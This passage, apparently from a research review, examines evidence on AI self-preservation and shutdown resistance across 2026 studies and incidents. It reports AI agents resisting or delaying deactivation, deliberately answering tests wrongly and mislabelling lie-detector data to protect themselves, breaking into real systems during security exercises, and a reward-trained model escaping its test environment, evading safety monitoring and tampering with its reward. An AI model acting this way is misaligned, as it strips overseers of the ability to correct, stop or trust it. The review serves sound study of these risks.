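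Incidents in 2026 partly fit this account. In four cases, Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. They had not been told which systems were off limits. Anthropic concluded in September that the models had pursued the exercise recklessly, and found no evidence that they had goals beyond it. When Anthropic replayed parts of Claude Opus 4.7's run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

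An unclear order doesn't fully explain what Claude Mythos 5 did, because the model also interpreted the facts in a way that let it continue. In its reasoning, it repeatedly described the internet as simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real. Making that evidence clearer hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence became unambiguous. But nobody was trying to shut these models down, and some of them tried to end the exercise themselves, so the incidents are evidence about persistence rather than survival.

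Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends stating a boundary as an order, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as a description of the test, which is close to DeepMind's remedy. Anthropic has also described cases that don't fit the unfinished-task account, in which models act on a motivation of their own against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model.

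### How current models respond

Newer tests cover more situations than one shutdown script. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted an order to stop into recordings of agents doing programming work and tested how seven models responded. The models could check a digital signature to see whether the order came from their operator. In 63,000 tests, they failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on one set of tasks, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions with real developers. The highest rate for any model on a single set was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B.

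Some models kept working even after confirming the signature on an order to stop. Kimi K3 verified one such order, then postponed stopping because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it. Among the models that gave a reason for continuing, many put the task first or said it was nearly done, which fits the unfinished-work explanation. Others found the order suspicious.

That suspicion can be reasonable. Without the signature check, Qwen's rate on the second set of tasks rose from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent, and Claude Fable 5's rose from 0 to 23 per cent. But when the researchers hid orders to stop in files the models were reading, which the models should have ignored, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. A model that seems determined to keep running may therefore only be doubting the source of the order, and one that seems obedient may stop whoever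 gives it.

In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates of self-preservation in 142 scenarios designed to provoke it. In each, a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself. In one, an agent in a hospital pharmacy learns that its own dose checks are faulty, and that filing the required report will get it deactivated. In 6,944 runs with 15 models, agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse such a step 26.4 per cent of the time. In 70 per cent of those cases, the step never happened.

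The rates ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Claude models also differed widely, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 61 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 among the lowest. Some of Haiku's rate may reflect caution, since it handed the decision back to the person in 43 per cent of its cases, which the benchmark counts as a delay.

Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Biyani and colleagues' main tests, it received a plain order to stop during routine work and failed to comply about 1 per cent of the time or less. Zhang and colleagues' scenarios usually combined several pressures, such as permanent deletion, little chance that anyone would check, and freedom for the agent to decide. A strong general drive to keep running should have appeared in both studies, but a drive to avoid deletion might not have appeared in Biyani and colleagues' tests, because stopping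 one programming session destroys nothing.

Zhang and colleagues also ran something close to the blocked-route test. In one group of scenarios, the agent had to carry out the step against itself, so it could avoid the step by doing nothing. Agents showed self-preservation in 30 per cent of these runs and blocked the step in 24 per cent, often by agreeing to it and never taking it. In another version, the step would go ahead unless the agent interfered. Self-preservation rose to 35 per cent, but most of the agents that showed it only objected. Fewer than half of them, or less than 18 per cent of all runs, found another way to stop the step when inaction no longer worked.

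### Protecting itself or protecting the work

When agents in the SurvAIval scenarios resisted, they cited their own fate in 37 per cent of cases, the task in 30 per cent and other people in 19 per cent. Such statements are weak evidence about causes, as Szeider's experiment with the useless relief tool suggested. A better method is to keep the decision the same and change who bears the cost. Zhang and colleagues did this with several pairs of scenarios:

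| What the agent did | When it would bear the cost | When it would not |
|---|---|---|
| Answered a knowledge test wrongly on purpose | 24% | 5% |
| Mislabelled transcripts used to train a lie detector | 21% | 7% |
| Resisted a cost cut | 51% | 64% |

In the first pair, a high score either would or would not lead to the agent being replaced and deleted. In the second, the detector would monitor either the agent or somebody else. These results are fairly good evidence that a minority of agents act differently when their own future is at stake. In the third pair, however, agents resisted a cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary software tool as when it would remove them, so self-protection can't explain most of that resistance.

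In a fourth comparison, a coding agent had to uninstall itself and delete its memory. It resisted in 10 per cent of runs, but in 54 per cent when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. The threatened loss of the notes therefore accounted for most of the resistance in the second version, though an observer who saw only that version might mistake it for fear of deletion.

The two kinds of resistance also had different causes. When the researchers replaced deletion with a restricted mode, resistance in which agents cited their own fate fell from 10 to 3 per cent of runs, while resistance in which they cited the task stayed at 12 per cent. When the researchers made the work less likely to fail without the agent, resistance citing the task roughly halved and resistance citing the agent's fate did not change.

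Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for inconsistency instead of resistance. They showed a model the test scores of an installed AI system and a slightly better candidate to replace it. The model answered once as the installed system and once as the candidate. The self-preservation rate is:

rate = scenarios where it keeps the old system in the first role and replaces it in the second ÷ all scenarios

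A model that judged only the scores would give the same answer in both roles and have a rate of 0. Of the 23 models, 13 had rates above 40 per cent. As the installed system, models often invented drawbacks of switching, which they dismissed when they played the candidate. When models judged the same scores as outsiders, they agreed with the candidate much more than with the installed system, so the inconsistency did not come mainly from a bias towards switching in the candidate role.

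But the same network played both roles, and only the prompt determined which one was "self". The model may have been arguing for its assigned character, as an actor would when playing an employee whose job is at risk. A low rate doesn't always show good judgement, either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 3.5 per cent, but in a more realistic version of the test it agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some with worse scores.

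*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews earlier evidence for self-preservation and calls it weakly positive. It points out that dramatic scenarios may trigger simpler patterns of behaviour that look like instrumental reasoning. The newer matched pairs reduce that problem and suggest that the agent's concern for its work and for its own fate both matter. To explain where either concern comes from, researchers have to vary what goes into the model.

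### Training text

Masumori and Ikegami attribute their agents' behaviour to the text that models learn from. People write as creatures that need to stay alive, so a model that predicts their writing learns to reason about food, danger and rivals as they do. Anthropic has given a similar explanation for why Claude blackmailed people in earlier tests. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company came to believe that the cause was internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation.

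Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the second version in *Alignment Pretraining* by training several models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion adjustable numbers and learned from about 550 billion tokens. The training data differed only in the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, including villains such as the computer HAL 9000. Two more learned from ordinary text plus about 1 per cent artificial documents, which showed AI systems in difficult situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

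The models then answered questions in the role of an AI assistant. Each question offered an acceptable action and a harmful one that would help with many goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The shares of harmful choices were:

| Training text | Questions that the added documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
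| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The text clearly affected the choices, and no reward signal was involved. But a model picking at random between two options would choose the harmful one 50 per cent of the time, so the ordinary model's 45 per cent is not a strong preference for harm, and 51 per cent is close to chance. Stories about dangerous AI seem to have weakened a preference for the acceptable action more than they created a preference for the harmful one. The additional bad examples made no difference on the questions they did not cover, whereas the good examples helped on both sets.

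Some of the effect survived later training, first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training). When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model still chose the harmful action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also ended up behaving better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

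The models were small and chose between two written options, and none of them received RLVR, training in which a program checks the answers. Every version of the training text also still contained human stories of survival, so the experiment does not test Masumori and Ikegami's broader explanation. Removing those stories would be much harder, because survival comes up in history, fiction, medicine and even cookery.

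Training on example answers can teach survival behaviour directly. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on single-reply examples which argued that shutdown would lose valuable experience and unfinished work. The models then argued for their own continuation in longer conversations about replacement and deactivation, which the training had not included. Other post-training can hide such statements. *Disentangling Self-Preservation in Language Models* reports that weakening the internal features that post-training uses for refusals or for the assistant's character made one Google model affirm self-preservation more often. A model that denies wanting to survive may therefore have learned mainly what an assistant is supposed to say.

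### Instructions

Changing the prompt can move the measured rates even more than changing the training text. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) added a short ending to 76 test scenarios, in two versions. The first was an instruction to put completing the objective first and keep the ability to act. The second was an instruction not to deceive or resist shutdown. Qwen3-30B Instruct gave answers that counted as instrumental behaviour 81.7 per cent of the time with the first ending and 2.8 per cent with the second. The first figure partly measures obedience, since the model had been instructed to do something close to the behaviour the test measured.

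Migliarini and colleagues made smaller changes to the wording. Without any added wording, the same Qwen model had a self-preservation rate of 76.6 per cent. Calling the new system a "competitor" raised the rate to 81.4 per cent, while describing it as a fine-tuned version of the old one lowered the rate to 67.9 per cent. Ordering the model to accept replacement lowered it to 32.1 per cent. The usual request to be honest, helpful and harmless had almost no effect, so a large reduction seems to have required an instruction about the choice itself.

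Migliarini and colleagues see the remaining 32.1 per cent as evidence of a robust objective that competes with instructions, but the model may also have been careless. After the same order, the figure fell to 3.2 per cent for the "Thinking" version of the model, which reasons before it answers. If survival were a strong objective, more reasoning should have helped the model find excuses to stay.

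Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt, the text in which a developer sets up the model, than in the user's message. They had expected models to give more weight to instructions in the system prompt.

Different instructions can therefore explain much of why the same model behaves differently in two tests. But a prompt can only bring out behaviour that training has made available, so instructions explain less about why models given the same prompt behave differently, as when GPT-4o attacked its neighbour and GPT-4.1 did not.

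### Reward

The most direct way to find out whether reward produces instrumental goals would be to test the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Early evidence suggested that reward might produce them. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Perez and colleagues that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. The models were answering questionnaires, and the reward came from human preferences rather than from success at a task.

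He and colleagues asked in 2025 whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. To test this, they wrote InstrumentalEval, the 76 scenarios that Hoscilowicz later used. The scenarios cover evading shutdown, breaking into computer systems, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deception. A second model judges whether each answer shows the behaviour. They compared models trained in different ways, but finished models also differ in their training text, size and other post-training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of reward.

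Alparslan and colleagues avoided much of this problem by following one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers publish versions from different points in its training. The October 2026 study put the same 76 scenarios to 16 of these versions, including:

| Stage of training | Instrumental answers | Scenarios out of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised training on example answers | 25.0% | 19 |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 29 |
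| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% | 35 |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% | 17 |
| End of RLVR | 11.8% | 9 |

Preference training caused most of the early rise. RLVR had added only six more scenarios when the rate peaked, and the rate then fell steeply. A larger model from the same family also had a lower rate at the end of RLVR (22.4 per cent) than after supervised training (35.5 per cent), though the researchers did not test the stages in between.

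The fall is more convincing than the rise. Two judge models agreed on only 68.75 per cent of answers on average and 55 per cent at the peak, close to the 50 per cent expected from two coin tosses. By the end of training, agreement had risen to 88 per cent. The abstract gives p-values of 0.015 and 0.03 for the overall fall, while the text gives 0.009 and 0.02. All four are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the mismatch makes the exact figures hard to trust.

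The limit on answer length may also have affected the result. The researchers cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens, and RLVR often makes models reason for longer. If the later versions were still reasoning when they reached the limit, the judge would have seen less of what they planned to do, and the rate could have fallen for that reason alone. Reporting how many answers reached the limit at each stage would settle whether the cutoff affected the rate.

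The study also left out OLMo-3's base model, so it cannot show how much of the initial 25 per cent came from predicting text. Hoscilowicz's comparison of Qwen3 models partly fills this gap, with these percentages of instrumental answers:

| Model | Prompt encourages it | Prompt forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.9 | 23.5 |
| 4B Instruct | 71.8 | 4.2 |
| 4B Thinking | 81.7 | 9.9 |
| 30B Base | 60.0 | 25.4 |
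| 30B Instruct | 81.7 | 2.8 |
| 30B Thinking | 73.2 | 4.2 |

The base models gave instrumental answers most of the time when the prompt encouraged them, so this behaviour does not require post-training. The trained models gave even more of these answers when the prompt encouraged them, and fewer than the base models when it discouraged them. Post-training seems to have made the models better at following the prompt, with no consistent sign that it gave them a survival goal. However, Hoscilowicz did not include a neutral prompt, so it is unclear what each model would do by default. The base models' figures also exclude nonsensical answers, which only those models produced.

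Migliarini and colleagues found a self-preservation rate of 33.2 per cent in Qwen3-30B Thinking and 76.6 per cent in the Instruct version. Reasoning before answering, rather than reward, could account for much of this difference, because switching off reasoning in the smaller Qwen3-8B raised its rate from 41.6 to 85.6 per cent without any change in its training. Reasoning may also help a model recognise the test. Telling the 30B Thinking model that this was an evaluation reduced its rate to 19.7 per cent, while the Instruct model's rate hardly changed.

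OLMo-3's result is not a strong test of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about training for success, either. Training a model with a program that checks maths answers does little to reward avoiding shutdown or gathering resources. The argument applies most clearly to long tasks full of obstacles, where persistence makes success more likely.

Anthropic tested a kind of reward closer to that concern by deliberately training a large model on 80 real training environments with flaws that let a model earn reward by cheating. Afterwards, the model strongly pursued high scores. In simulations it broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring to cheat. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

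The model would also tamper with its own reward function, which the CoinRun agents had no way to do. The result supports part of Cotra's argument, that training can favour aiming at reward when cheating earns more than doing what people wanted. It also limits Turner's claim that there is no particular reason to expect a system to pursue reward, since repeated success at cheating may be one.

None of this behaviour requires a wish to survive. But a model that pursues its score this persistently would have a reason to resist being shut down before it finished. In that case, rewarding it for accepting interruptions would matter more than removing frightening stories about AI from its training text.
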